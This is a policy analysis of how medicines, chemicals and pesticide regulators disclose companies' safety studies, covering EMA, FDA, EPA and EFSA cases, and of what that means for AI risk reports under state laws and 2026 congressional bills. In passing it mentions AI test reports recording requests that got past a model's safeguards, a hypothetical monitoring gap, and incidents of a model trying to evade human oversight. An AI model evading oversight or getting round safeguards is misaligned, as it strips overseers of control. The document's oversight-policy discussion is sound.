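In June 2007 Peter Gøtzsche and Anders Jørgensen, researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Denmark, asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for unpublished trial reports on anti-obesity drugs. They believed companies often published only their favorable results. The Independent's *Drug regulator accused of harming patients with secrecy* quoted their estimate that selective reporting about the painkiller Vioxx had probably caused 100,000 unnecessary heart attacks in the United States. EMA refused in order to protect the companies' commercial interests.

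The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, Nikiforos Diamandouros, who, unlike them, could read the reports. After inspecting them, he concluded that disclosure wouldn't harm the companies, and in June 2010 he recommended that EMA release the reports or give convincing reasons not to. He called EMA's refusal maladministration, according to PharmaTimes' *EU drugs agency slammed again over data access*. EMA then agreed to release the reports. By that time, the maker of one of the two drugs, rimonabant, had withdrawn it from the market.

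On November 30, 2010, EMA adopted a policy of refusing access only when an exception in Regulation 1049/2001 applied. It also identified in advance which parts of a company's application were normally confidential. Under its guidance, the data in clinical study reports can generally be released, with possible redactions in exceptional cases, such as a new kind of study design.

The new policy didn't prevent EMA from redacting too much. In 2013 EMA decided to release three reports on Humira, an anti-inflammatory drug, but the manufacturer, AbbVie, sued, and EMA eventually released heavily redacted copies. The next Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, asked EMA 76 questions about the redactions, and in January 2015 EMA conceded that it couldn't justify many of them, according to BioWorld's *EMA in major climbdown on data transparency*. A requester who couldn't see the redacted text would have had trouble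 asking such detailed questions.

### The PTC and MSD judgments

Companies then argued in court that trial reports were confidential as a class. PTC Therapeutics made Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In July 2015, a year after the drug was approved, another drug company asked EMA for the report on the main trial. PTC wanted EMA to withhold the whole report and refused to mark particular passages as confidential.

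EMA decided to release PTC's clinical trial report with its own redactions. It removed batch numbers, details of equipment and laboratory methods, discussions with the FDA about the trial's design, and dates that might identify patients. PTC sued, and a court blocked the release while the case was pending.

The General Court (2018) ruled against PTC, holding that no general presumption of confidentiality protects clinical study reports. EMA had finished the approval procedure, so disclosure couldn't disrupt it, and the EU's medicines laws don't restrict access to the file. PTC pointed out that those laws require EMA to publish only three documents about each drug. The court answered that a list of what an agency must publish doesn't make everything else confidential. PTC also complained that redacting the report line by line was a heavy burden, but the court didn't accept this as a reason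 to refuse access.

PTC appealed, and Gerard Hogan, an adviser to the Court of Justice, sided with it. He recommended that the judges treat trial data as presumptively confidential (Kelly and Ewert, 2019, *Clinical Trial Data Are Presumptively Confidential, Opines EU Advocate General*). The judges declined on January 22, 2020, and ruled the same day against MSD Animal Health, which wanted EMA to withhold toxicology reports on a veterinary drug.

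The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) states that a company opposing disclosure must identify the passages whose release would harm it, describe the nature, purpose and scope of the data in them, and explain how the harm would occur. A general warning that competitors might misuse the report isn't enough. The company must do this before the agency decides. PTC later submitted witness statements, but the judges disregarded them because EMA hadn't had them when it made its decision.

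*Third-party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency* (Stockebrandt, 2020) considers this burden disproportionate because companies have to assess huge files in advance in case a competitor requests them. The deadlines are short, but the company knows best which passages contain its secrets, and officials would have to guess if it didn't have to point them out.

The Court of Justice held that EMA didn't have to apply a general presumption of confidentiality to these reports, but it didn't repeat the General Court's finding that no such presumption exists, so that question remains open. The title of a 2021 case note, *We Can Only Presume*, describes the relationship between presumptions and commercial interests as "Shrouded in Mist". An AI company therefore can't force the AI Office to presume that all Model Reports are confidential, but the judgments don't clearly prevent the AI Office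 from choosing to do so.

The General Court's reasoning would still help someone requesting a Model Report. The EU's code of practice requires companies to publish only a summary of the report, and the Commission might argue that the rest is therefore secret, which is close to the argument PTC lost. The Commission's best reply is that no approval decision ends its supervision of an AI model, so its work on the report may still be in progress when the request arrives. PTC made a similar argument, because Translarna had only a conditional approval and EMA was still waiting for more data, but the Court of Justice treated the conditional approval as a separate decision that was already complete.

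### Later rulings

In July 2024, the General Court demanded the same kind of detail from the Commission, which had redacted its COVID-19 vaccine contracts. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2024) reported that the Commission hadn't adequately explained, for example, how disclosing the contracts' definition of "wilful misconduct" would harm the manufacturers.

EMA won a case about technical data on November 19, 2025. A member of the public had asked for documents about the composition of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, and EMA released them without some numerical test results. The judges read the unredacted documents and agreed that the figures would save competitors time and money, according to Altius' *EU General Court* (2026). The requester argued that the public had an interest in the vaccine's safety, but didn't show how these figures would serve it. The requester has appealed.

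Companies also continue to sue. EMA's *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* (2026) describes a suit that Mylan filed in September 2025 over EMA's decision to release part of a periodic safety update report, a recurring review of a drug's risks and benefits. Mylan dropped the suit, and the court closed the case in January 2026. Of the records that drug regulators hold, periodic safety update reports are probably the closest to an AI developer's internal-use risk summary.

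### Publication without a request

Under a separate program, Policy 0070, EMA publishes trial reports without waiting for a request. The policy covers applications submitted since January 1, 2015, and the first reports appeared in October 2016. The applicant proposes redactions and EMA checks them. Readers have to log in and accept terms that forbid using the reports to get their own products approved.

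EMA suspended the program in 2018 "to support business continuity", according to Pink Sheet's *EMA Looks For Efficiencies For Companies*, as it was moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. It later published reports on COVID-19 products, but for other medicines it resumed publication only for those its expert committee assessed from September 2023 onward. Researchers could still request records during the gap, as Gøtzsche and Jørgensen had, because EMA can suspend its own policy but not Regulation 1049/2001.

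EMA restarted publication with drugs that contained new active substances. Since April 2025, the policy has also covered other new drugs and major new uses of existing ones, according to Kirkegaard (2025). It includes applications that EMA's committee rejected or the company withdrew. According to the plans in Quigley's *Clinical data publication* (2024), the policy still excludes generic drugs and biosimilars, which are close copies of existing drugs. EMA must now publish the clinical data within 120 days of the committee's opinion (Mondaq, *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data*).

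| EMA in 2025 | Planned publication | Records requests |
|---|---|---|
| Pages released | 2,439,274 | 207,730 |
| Cases | 92 application procedures | 732 requests received |
| Refusals | Not applicable | 14, of 475 requests closed |
| Waiting at year's end | No figure given | 421 requests that staff hadn't started |

Planned publication produced almost 12 times as many pages as requests did. It also serves different readers. Drug companies made 45% of the requests, while journalists made only 11 that year. Anyone with an account can read what EMA publishes, including people who would not have known which report to request.

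EMA's generous policy on exceptions hasn't made it fast. It refused very few requests, but at its 2025 pace it would need more than ten months to clear the ones it hadn't started. It also releases large files in batches. In *Decision in case 1602/2016/JAS*, the European Ombudsman found the pace of release reasonable because the researcher had asked for tens of thousands of pages.

### What the FDA publishes

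When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, federal law requires it to publish an "action package" within 30 days. This contains the FDA scientists' reviews, a summary of their conclusions and disagreements, and the decision, so readers can learn if a reviewer opposed the approval and why. The package doesn't include the company's full trial reports. In 2025 the FDA also began publishing letters telling companies why it wouldn't approve their drugs.

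The rules for the company's own data depend on the product. For vaccines and other biological products, an FDA regulation makes all safety and effectiveness data available once the agency issues a license, except in extraordinary circumstances. Manufacturing methods stay secret. For ordinary drugs, the full data generally become available only later, such as when the company abandons its application or the FDA can first approve a generic version. Until then, a requester has to overcome Exemption 4.

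Sarepta's drug and PTC's Translarna treat the same disease, but the companies' reports were treated differently in the United States and Europe. In the US, Charles Seife sued unsuccessfully over Sarepta's drug, and the FDA could redact parts of the company's reports because rivals might use the details. In Europe, EMA could give PTC's report to an actual rival because PTC hadn't identified the details whose release would hurt it.

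In 2018 the FDA ran a pilot to publish parts of trial reports with companies' consent. Only one company took part, with a single drug, and the FDA ended the pilot. AI regulators should expect a similar response if they ask developers to volunteer their risk reports for publication.

### The Pfizer vaccine file

The FDA licensed Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine in August 2021. Within days, a group called Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency requested the data behind the license, and it soon sued the agency. An FDA regulation already made the safety and effectiveness data available for public disclosure, so the two sides mainly disputed how quickly the agency had to release it.

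The FDA offered to release more than 12,000 pages by the end of January 2022, but told the court it could not commit to more than 500 pages a month after that (FDA, 2021). The whole file was about 450,000 pages, so releasing it at that rate would have taken about 75 years.

On January 6, 2022, in *Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency v. Food and Drug Administration*, Judge Mark Pittman of the federal district court in Fort Worth, Texas, ordered the FDA to produce 55,000 pages every 30 days. The agency could redact exempt passages but had to release the rest on schedule. Pittman quoted a congressional report's statement that excessive delay is "often tantamount to denial".

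The FDA (2022) told Pittman that it was hiring extra staff and that compliance would cost at least $4 million to $5 million, but that it still couldn't guarantee success. The two sides later agreed to change the rate. By December 19, 2023, the agency had met its obligations under the order, according to *Children's Health Def. v. FDA* (2024), the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of another court's decision. The agency therefore finished the work in less than two years, after proposing to spread it over 75.

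Pittman's order was unusual. The Washington judge in the Children's Health Defense case considered the FDA's proposed rate typical of what courts there require, even when the public interest is substantial. Most requesters seeking a file this large should expect a rate closer to 500 pages a month than to 55,000.

The faster schedule also put other requesters at a disadvantage. In a second suit by the same group, Pittman rejected a schedule that would have taken at least 23.5 years. From July 2023 the FDA had to produce 90,000 to 180,000 pages of vaccine records a month. A judge in a third case agreed in July 2025 that this had imposed "an extraordinary workload" while the agency was losing staff, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Wright v. HHS* (2025). Requesters who hadn't gone to court, or who had a less sympathetic judge, were competing for the same reviewers.

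Delay can thus keep a record from the public even if no exemption applies. The delay would have been shorter if the company had proposed its redactions without waiting for a request, as companies do under Policy 0070. Narrower exemptions wouldn't have shortened it much, because staff would still have had to check every page for manufacturing secrets and patients' details.

### What the Tamiflu reports changed

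Governments spent heavily on stockpiles of the flu drug Tamiflu in the 2000s, partly because they hoped it would keep people out of hospital. A 2003 analysis funded by its manufacturer, Roche, pooled ten trials and found that the drug cut hospital admissions by more than half. Eight of those trials had never appeared in full in a journal. In 2009 the Japanese pediatrician Keiji Hayashi pointed out that a review by Cochrane, an international network that evaluates medical evidence, had relied on the 2003 analysis without seeing the trials behind it.

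Cochrane's reviewers decided to work from clinical study reports instead, and obtained 107 of them on Tamiflu and a similar drug, Relenza, from EMA and the two manufacturers. Their formal analysis of Tamiflu covered 20 trials with 9,623 participants. Jefferson, Jones and colleagues published the results in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (2014). They found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, but found no reduction in hospital admissions. Among people taking the drug, about one extra person in 28 felt nauseous and one extra in 22 vomited.

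The full reports also let the reviewers see how the trials had measured each result. Tamiflu appeared to reduce pneumonia, but the effect wasn't statistically significant in the trials that used a more detailed form to diagnose it. Journal articles seldom include the blank form.

Researchers still disagree about how well Tamiflu (oseltamivir) works in severe flu. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* states that the drug shortens symptoms by up to a day, but that no randomized trials can settle whether it prevents severe outcomes. Observational studies suggest that it lowers the risk of death in severely ill patients. The released reports therefore removed the best trial evidence for one claimed benefit, but did not show that stockpiling the drug was a mistake.

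### What AI regulators could copy

A standard format would make AI risk reports quicker to redact and easier to compare. Clinical study reports follow an international template, so EMA could decide once how to treat each type of information. The code of practice already specifies what a Model Report must cover, and the AI Office could publish a guide to how each type of information in it should be treated. The internal-use risk summaries sent to American states have no template, so one developer might describe every failure of its monitoring software while another reports only its overall conclusion.

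Releasing documents at a fixed time would spare requesters the wait and give companies time to prepare. Drug regulators can count the days to release from an approval decision, but AI models have no equivalent approval. The AI Office could count from the day a model goes on sale, and a state could count from the end of the quarter that an internal-use summary covers. The period should probably be shorter than EMA's 120 days because a developer may replace a model within months, whereas the Tamiflu review still mattered 15 years after the drug's approval.

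Redaction by passage seems the easiest practice to transfer to AI safety documents. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, had to mark the confidential parts of its six-page summary and explain why each was confidential. It could easily explain this for the description of its monitor, but not for the nine-day gap. If Larkfield asked for the whole summary to stay secret and gave no details, as PTC did, officials could make their own redactions and release the rest.

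Legislators in California, New York and Illinois would have to change the law for this to happen, because officials there can withhold the whole summary. The AI Office could do it under its existing rules, at least when no proceedings are open.

### Dangerous capabilities and other differences

A drug company's clinical trial reports are useful to its competitors but rarely help anyone hurt people. But an AI test report might describe how testers used a model to plan an attack with a pathogen, or which request got past its safeguards. The developer may have no commercial reason to keep such a passage secret. A system that relies on companies to show how disclosure would harm them could therefore miss the most dangerous text, so officials would need their own experts to look for it.

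Removing the instructions might not be enough, because an attacker would still learn which model to use from a sentence saying that one model gives much better help with a weapon than its rivals. A regulator could withhold that sentence until the developer had fixed the problem. But if the developer has released the model's weights for anyone to download, it can't fix the copies people already have, and publishing the sentence may never be safe.

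Drug companies also have a protection that AI developers lack, called data exclusivity. For several years after a drug is approved, EU law stops competitors from relying on the original company's trial data to get a generic version approved, even if the data are public. EMA cited this protection when it released PTC's report. Larkfield's rivals don't need an approval that would depend on its data, so they could copy a useful safety technique from a published report. That might be good for the public, but it gives Larkfield a stronger reason to ask for redactions.

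Outsiders would also find an AI report harder to check. Cochrane's reviewers could recalculate Tamiflu's effects from the trial data they had. A researcher checking a test of an AI model may need the model, the exact questions and the computing power to run them. Publishing the questions can ruin the test, because developers may then train later models on them, deliberately or not. A summary as short as Larkfield's contains almost nothing to recalculate, so a researcher could use it to ask better questions but not to check whether the company had assessed the risk correctly.

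## Chemicals and pesticides: laws that limit secrecy for safety studies

The European Medicines Agency began releasing trial reports by changing its own policy. For industrial chemicals, pesticides and food, legislators required disclosure by law, so a company can't keep a safety study secret just because it is commercially valuable. California, New York and Illinois instead exempted whole classes of AI safety reports from disclosure.

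### The safety-study rule for chemicals

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates industrial chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA). Congress rewrote section 14 of the Act, on confidentiality, in 2016. The current text, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 2613* of the U.S. Code, forbids EPA to disclose confidential business information that companies submit under the Act, but the ban doesn't cover health and safety studies. Section 14 also bars EPA from using FOIA's Exemption 4 to refuse a request for such a study, which the agency could otherwise have done.

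The rule covers studies of chemicals already on sale. It also covers chemicals for which the Act requires testing or advance notice to EPA, so a study can become public before anyone sells the chemical. A similar AI law could cover models a company uses only internally.

Companies can keep two kinds of information in a study secret: anything that discloses how they make or process the chemical, and the proportions of a mixture. They have also tried to withhold the chemical's name, which makes a study much less useful because nobody can avoid an unnamed chemical. In 2010 EPA announced that it would reject nearly all claims that the name is confidential, according to its *TSCA Confidential Business Information*. Test results published by an AI regulator would likewise be much less useful if they didn't name the model.

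If a law like this applied to the internal-use risk summary from Larkfield, the invented developer, the description of its monitoring software could stay secret because it resembles a manufacturing process. The software's failure to record anything for nine days is a safety finding, so the journalist wouldn't have to argue about whether disclosure would hurt Larkfield's business. Legislators would need to define "safety study" to include a company's own risk assessment and make an exception for dangerous details, such as how to get around a safeguard.

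### Justifying and renewing secrecy

For other information, a company must claim confidentiality when it submits the document. It must state that it has kept the information private, that no other federal law requires disclosure, that rivals couldn't easily work out the information from the product, and that disclosure would probably cause "substantial harm" to its competitive position. The Supreme Court removed a similar harm requirement from FOIA in the 2019 food stamp case, so a chemical company has more to prove than a company that relies on Exemption 4 alone. Most claims also need a written justification, although claims for customer names, production volumes and manufacturing details don't.

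EPA has 90 days to review a confidentiality claim. It must check nearly all claims for chemical names and at least a quarter of the other claims that need justification. If it misses the deadline, the claim remains in force. A company that loses can sue to block release, and EPA normally has to wait for the court's decision.

Most confidentiality claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies another ten, with no limit on renewals. Claims for the types of information that need no justification don't expire. The first claims under the 2016 rules reached their expiry dates in June 2026. According to EPA's *CBI Claim Expiration*, the agency posts lists of expiring claims and may release the information without further notice if a company doesn't request an extension in time. EPA expects expirations to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027, according to the law firm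 Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation*. Journalists can use the lists to choose what to request.

Ten years would be too long for AI reports, since developers often replace models within months. Two or three years might be enough to protect a developer's lead over its rivals.

EPA must also disclose a genuine trade secret if disclosure is necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk, and it may not consider the cost to the company. SB 53 has no such override for the reports it exempts.

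### How EPA has applied the rules

Before 2016, EPA rarely checked companies' claims that information was confidential. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in 1994 that EPA considered many of these claims unnecessary but lacked the resources to challenge large numbers of them. In 2009, GAO's *Chemical Regulation* found that about 95% of companies' notices for new chemicals contained some information marked confidential. GAO reported in 2013 that nobody knew how many claims were justified, because EPA still didn't routinely challenge them.

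*Decades of Out of Control CBI*, by the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund, describes a 1992 study that EPA commissioned. The study found that companies made more secrecy claims as they learned that excessive ones had little or no consequence. They even claimed secrecy for information that plainly didn't qualify.

Under regular reviews, EPA has since rejected many confidentiality claims. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* lists 10,693 final decisions on cases received between June 2016 and April 2025. EPA approved 61% in full. It denied 28% in full and 11% in part, even though companies knew that it might check their claims. The figures cover all kinds of confidentiality claims, not just those about safety studies, and some denials may reflect missing paperwork.

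The backlog is large, but its size is unclear. EPA lists 17,364 cases as still under review, but subtracting the finished cases from its total of 25,027 leaves about 7,500.

EDF has also criticized the quality of EPA's reviews. According to EDF, in an early set of decisions EPA approved 97.8% of confidentiality claims in whole or in part and gave the same one-sentence explanation 608 times. In another case, EDF accused EPA of breaking the law by accepting a confidentiality claim for health and safety studies, including four for which the public couldn't see even a summary. A clear disclosure rule has little effect if officials accept companies' claims without checking them.

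In 2019, EDF won part of a lawsuit over the reviews. The D.C. Circuit ruled that EPA had acted arbitrarily by not asking companies whether rivals could discover a chemical's identity through reverse engineering. EPA added questions about this the next year.

Companies object that competitors get expensive research for free. Bergeson, Roberts and Engler (2019), whose firm advises chemical companies, argue that access to safety studies should reflect the intellectual property in them. Businesses do often use the law to request information that their competitors submitted, according to *TSCA §14-Protection of Confidential Information*.

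### Pesticide studies and multinational rivals

The federal pesticide law, FIFRA, limits who can see a study, but its disclosure rules give the public access to the methods and results of tests on a registered pesticide and to data about its effects on people, wildlife and the environment. These rules are in the U.S. Code's *Protection of trade secrets and other information*. Manufacturing processes and the identity of deliberately added inert ingredients stay secret unless EPA finds that people need the information to avoid an unreasonable risk.

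EPA may not knowingly give a company's data to anyone working for a foreign or multinational pesticide producer unless the company consents. A limited exception covers public proceedings about a pesticide's risks. Anyone who wants to inspect the data must affirm that they won't pass it to such a producer, and lying is a federal crime. EPA records the person's name and tells the company who inspected the data.

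This makes sense because the law already limits how rivals can use the data in the United States. A company gets ten years of exclusive use for data on a new active ingredient, and rivals must offer to pay for using other data during the first 15 years. But a competitor could still use a full study to get a pesticide approved in a country without such rules.

An AI law could require the same affirmation to keep safety reports from rival developers. But a journalist who signed it might not be able to post the full report online, because competitors would read it there. Researchers who sometimes work with AI companies might be unsure whether they could sign, and people who need to stay anonymous couldn't use the system.

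### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

The pesticide maker Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data for EPA, sued over the 1978 amendments to FIFRA. The amendments opened most safety data to the public and let EPA use one company's data to assess another's product. Monsanto argued that this was a "taking" under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use.

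In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984), the justices agreed that a trade secret can be property if state law treats it that way. Whether EPA would be taking that property depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. The answer was different for three periods:

| Date of submission | Rule at the time | Would disclosure be a taking? |
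|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | FIFRA had no rule on releasing safety data | No |
| October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978 | FIFRA barred EPA from releasing data that the company had marked as trade secrets, if EPA agreed | Yes, for genuine trade secrets |
| From October 1, 1978 | FIFRA allowed EPA to release most safety data | No |

When Monsanto submitted data from October 1978 onward, it knew the conditions and chose to accept them in return for permission to sell its products. The court held that this exchange "can hardly be called a taking" if the conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

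For the earliest data, the majority held that the Trade Secrets Act did not guarantee confidentiality, even though it already made unauthorized disclosure a crime. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed because she thought a criminal penalty gave companies at least as much reason to expect secrecy as the 1972 promise did.

Under the 1978 law, Monsanto couldn't stop EPA from releasing even the data from the middle period. It could only sue the government for compensation afterward. The trial judge had thought the public needed nothing beyond EPA's approval and the product label. The Supreme Court left that question to Congress and added that disclosure lets the public check EPA's decisions.

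### Opening AI reports, past and future

A legislature can make future AI safety reports public much more easily than reports already filed. If it repeals an exemption before a developer files a report, the developer can't reasonably expect secrecy.

But advance notice doesn't guarantee that a disclosure law will survive. In 2002 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let officials publish cigarette ingredients, even though companies would have known about possible publication when they filed their ingredient lists. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Supreme Court also refused to treat permission to sell an ordinary product as a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for property. It said Monsanto's case was different because it involved hazardous substances. A state would therefore have to argue that frontier models are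 more like pesticides than raisins, and the state AI laws' focus on catastrophic risk would support that argument.

xAI's suit against another California law is testing these arguments. The law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, with no exception for trade secrets, and covers models released since 2022. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block it while the case continues, finding that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where briefs were due in July, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

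The law is harder to defend when applied to older models because, as the law firm Jones Walker points out, their developers had no advance notice of the duty to disclose. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, agrees that this part is weaker, but thinks xAI should have expected regulation in such a new industry. He also warns that companies' expectations will be harder to change once the law has settled them. State exemptions for AI reports are already settling some of these expectations.

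Suppose California repeals its exemption in 2029 and tries to publish the summary that Larkfield filed in 2027. Larkfield would argue that SB 53 promised secrecy, as FIFRA did between 1972 and 1978. This argument would be fairly strong, because developers file these summaries confidentially and only staff who need to know can read them. The argument would be weaker for incident reports, which SB 53 lets officials share widely.

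Larkfield would also have to show that the information was a trade secret. The design of its monitor might qualify, although the design could be worth little by 2029. The nine-day gap probably wouldn't, since it gives rivals nothing to copy. California could therefore publish the old summaries with genuine trade secrets removed, with little risk of having to pay compensation. If it published everything, it might have to pay for the secrets.

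TSCA also offers a compromise for old records. If someone requests information under FOIA, EPA must review the company's confidentiality claim, even if it predates 2016, and require the company to justify it again where necessary. A state could do the same with AI reports and continue to withhold only the passages whose secrecy the developer can still justify.

### The glyphosate rulings

The EU requires disclosure of some information about chemicals through Regulation 1367/2006, which applies an international treaty on environmental information to EU institutions. Under Regulation 1049/2001, a requester normally has to show that the public interest in disclosure outweighs a company's commercial interests. Regulation 1367/2006 treats the public interest as outweighing those interests if the information "relates to emissions into the environment". This rule doesn't override the exception for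 investigations.

Requesters twice used this rule to get studies on the weedkiller glyphosate from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). In 2014 Anthony Tweedale asked for two toxicity studies that officials had used to set a safe daily intake. Four Green members of the European Parliament later requested parts of the cancer studies, according to Agence Europe's *EFSA should have published toxicity and carcinogenicity studies of glyphosate*. EFSA refused both requests, partly to protect the companies that owned the studies.

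The EU General Court annulled both refusals on March 7, 2019, in *Tweedale v EFSA* (2019) and a parallel judgment. Farmers spray glyphosate on fields, so normal use releases it into the environment. According to the European Ombudsman's (2019) summary of both judgments, the court held that the public has an interest in understanding both what the emissions are and how they could affect the environment. Laboratory studies of the chemical's effects therefore counted as information about emissions, and EFSA couldn't rely on commercial interests to withhold them.

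The emissions rule won't make most of a Model Report public, because a cyberattack or a biological weapon made with a model's help isn't an emission from the model. But the EU could write a similar rule for AI, under which the public interest in disclosing information about catastrophic risk automatically outweighs commercial interests. The rule would still need to protect security, and the EU would have to decide whether the exception for investigations should apply once the AI Office opened proceedings.

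### Publishing food safety studies on submission

Tweedale waited about five years for his judgment. The EU has since made such requests less necessary with Regulation 2019/1381, which followed a petition against glyphosate signed by more than a million people. Since March 27, 2021, EFSA has had to publish the studies that companies submit with applications for products such as pesticides and food additives. It publishes them early enough for outside scientists to comment while it is still assessing the product.

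Companies can ask EFSA to keep certain types of information confidential, including manufacturing processes and business strategy, but they must show that disclosure could significantly harm their interests. Even then, EFSA must publish information that supports its conclusions about foreseeable effects on health or the environment. As with medicines, rivals can read a published study but can't freely use it to get their own products approved.

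The regulation also covers studies that a company might prefer not to submit. Companies must tell EFSA about each study they commission for an application, including its subject, the laboratory and the planned dates. If a listed study is missing from the application without a good reason, EFSA can't treat the application as valid.

A register like this could be as valuable for AI as publishing the reports. A developer might run several tests of whether a model can help make a weapon and describe only those with reassuring results in its Model Report, and readers would not know. Developers run far too many automated tests to register each one, but they could register the main tests for catastrophic risk before running them. The AI Office could then ask what happened to any that were missing from the report.

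## Disclosure clauses in the 2026 bills before Congress

Several 2026 bills in Congress would require AI developers to send safety reports to federal agencies. Most would also exempt at least some of those reports from FOIA, as the three state laws exempt theirs from state records laws.

None of the bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. The wording still matters because legislators reuse it. New York, for example, copied California's exemption along with a cross-reference that no longer fit.

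### What an Exemption 3 clause does

To qualify under FOIA's Exemption 3, a secrecy statute must either leave officials no discretion or specify what they may withhold. A statute enacted since 2009 must also cite Exemption 3 (section 552(b)(3) of title 5).

If an agency relies on Exemption 4 to withhold a company's risk summary, a journalist can argue that the information isn't commercial, that the company doesn't keep it private, or that release would cause only embarrassment. None of these arguments matters under Exemption 3, where the judge asks whether the statute qualifies and whether the record belongs to the class the statute describes. The foreseeable harm rule doesn't apply under Exemption 3 either.

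The records a journalist can obtain depend on how the exemption is worded. If a clause exempts "reports", a staff memo about a report falls under FOIA's ordinary rules. If it exempts "information submitted", officials can also redact any submitted information that the memo repeats. Neither wording clearly covers a score that government staff measured or a reminder to a company that filed nothing.

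### The Great American AI Act draft

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft dated June 2 from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would establish CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models, in statute. Information that developers share with CAISI for its testing and research would be exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act (5 U.S.C. 552(b)(3)), and CAISI could publish it only with the developer's consent. Governments couldn't use it to regulate the developer.

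A second clause exempts audit reports. Large developers would hire licensed private auditors, who would send their findings to CAISI. Nobody would have to publish the individual reports, but CAISI would publish summaries of the findings across companies.

A different part of the draft covers incident reports, which are due within 15 days. That part has no FOIA clause, though it lets only staff with a need to know see the reports. CAISI could argue that the first exemption covers them anyway, but that exemption applies to information provided under the subsection listing CAISI's duties, and the list doesn't mention incident reports.

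These provisions would all expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. The 2015 cybersecurity law preserves secrecy for information shared before it expires, but the draft's sections on CAISI, reporting and audits don't. After the expiry date, a journalist could request old files and dispute whether Exemption 4 covers them. The company that filed them would struggle to claim that it had expected permanent secrecy, since the expiry date was in the law when it filed.

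### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill developed from the draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would send reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, and large developers would also file summaries of internal-use risks every three months or on another agreed schedule.

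Section 4 of the bill, which creates both duties, has no FOIA exemption. It lets developers file confidentially and limits access to staff who need to know, but it doesn't cite Exemption 3. An official who wanted to withhold an incident report would therefore probably have to use Exemption 4 and explain what harm releasing it would cause. Officials in California, New York and Illinois don't have to give an explanation.

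Section 4 would also make more documents subject to FOIA requests. Under the state laws, a company that redacts its published safety framework keeps the full version, but the FRONTIER Act would require it to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Exemption 4 would still protect trade secrets in that copy, but a requester could ask a judge to review what the company had removed.

Section 5 covers "very large" developers, whose revenue exceeds $5 billion and whose AI spending is at least $10 billion over three years. A licensed outside organization would assess each developer's safety practices at least every six months and send the full report to the Under Secretary. Section 5(r) exempts these reports and their supporting materials from "section 552", which is all of FOIA, and doesn't cite paragraph (b)(3).

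This omission may be a mistake, and it could make the exemption vulnerable in court. In 2020, two appeals courts disagreed over whether Exemption 3 covers a spending law that restricts the release of gun-tracing data and also lacks the citation. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that it doesn't, while the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that it does, reasoning that one Congress can't bind the next. The government would have a better argument here than in the gun cases, because section 5(r) at least names FOIA. The draft's audit clause also lacks the citation, and adding "(b)(3)" to each clause would fix both.

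The public would get redacted versions of the assessments within 30 days. The bill allows redactions that protect a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", a ground missing from the June draft. Companies could try to use it to withhold almost any detail of their safeguards. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who opt in, could ask the Under Secretary to review an excessive redaction, but members of the public couldn't.

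The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee, where it was still pending in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted the committee to consider amendments and vote that month (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

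### Broader secrecy in three other proposals

Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) has the strictest secrecy clause for mandatory reports. Everything developers submit would be exempt from disclosure under FOIA Exemption 3, and no state or local records law could require its release. Developers would have seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce on a much wider range of events than the state laws cover, including a model trying to evade human oversight, a newly discovered ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons, and some near misses.

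The bill would also keep the reports out of most court cases. People suing a developer couldn't obtain its report or use it as evidence, although they could still prove the same facts from other sources. The Secretary would have 48 hours to inform congressional leaders and some committee chairs about reports of imminent or continuing danger. The bill doesn't require even an anonymized count of the reports to be made public.

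Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would let companies, researchers and others voluntarily report incidents to NIST. The bill would exempt these submissions from disclosure under FOIA Exemption 3 and state records laws, but NIST would use them, along with public reports, to build a public database of incidents. The descriptions would have to protect the identity of "those affected", unless they consent to being named. NIST would also have to identify causal factors, including the AI system, so the database might name a model but not the victim. The developer could argue that it was also affected and that its identity should be protected too.

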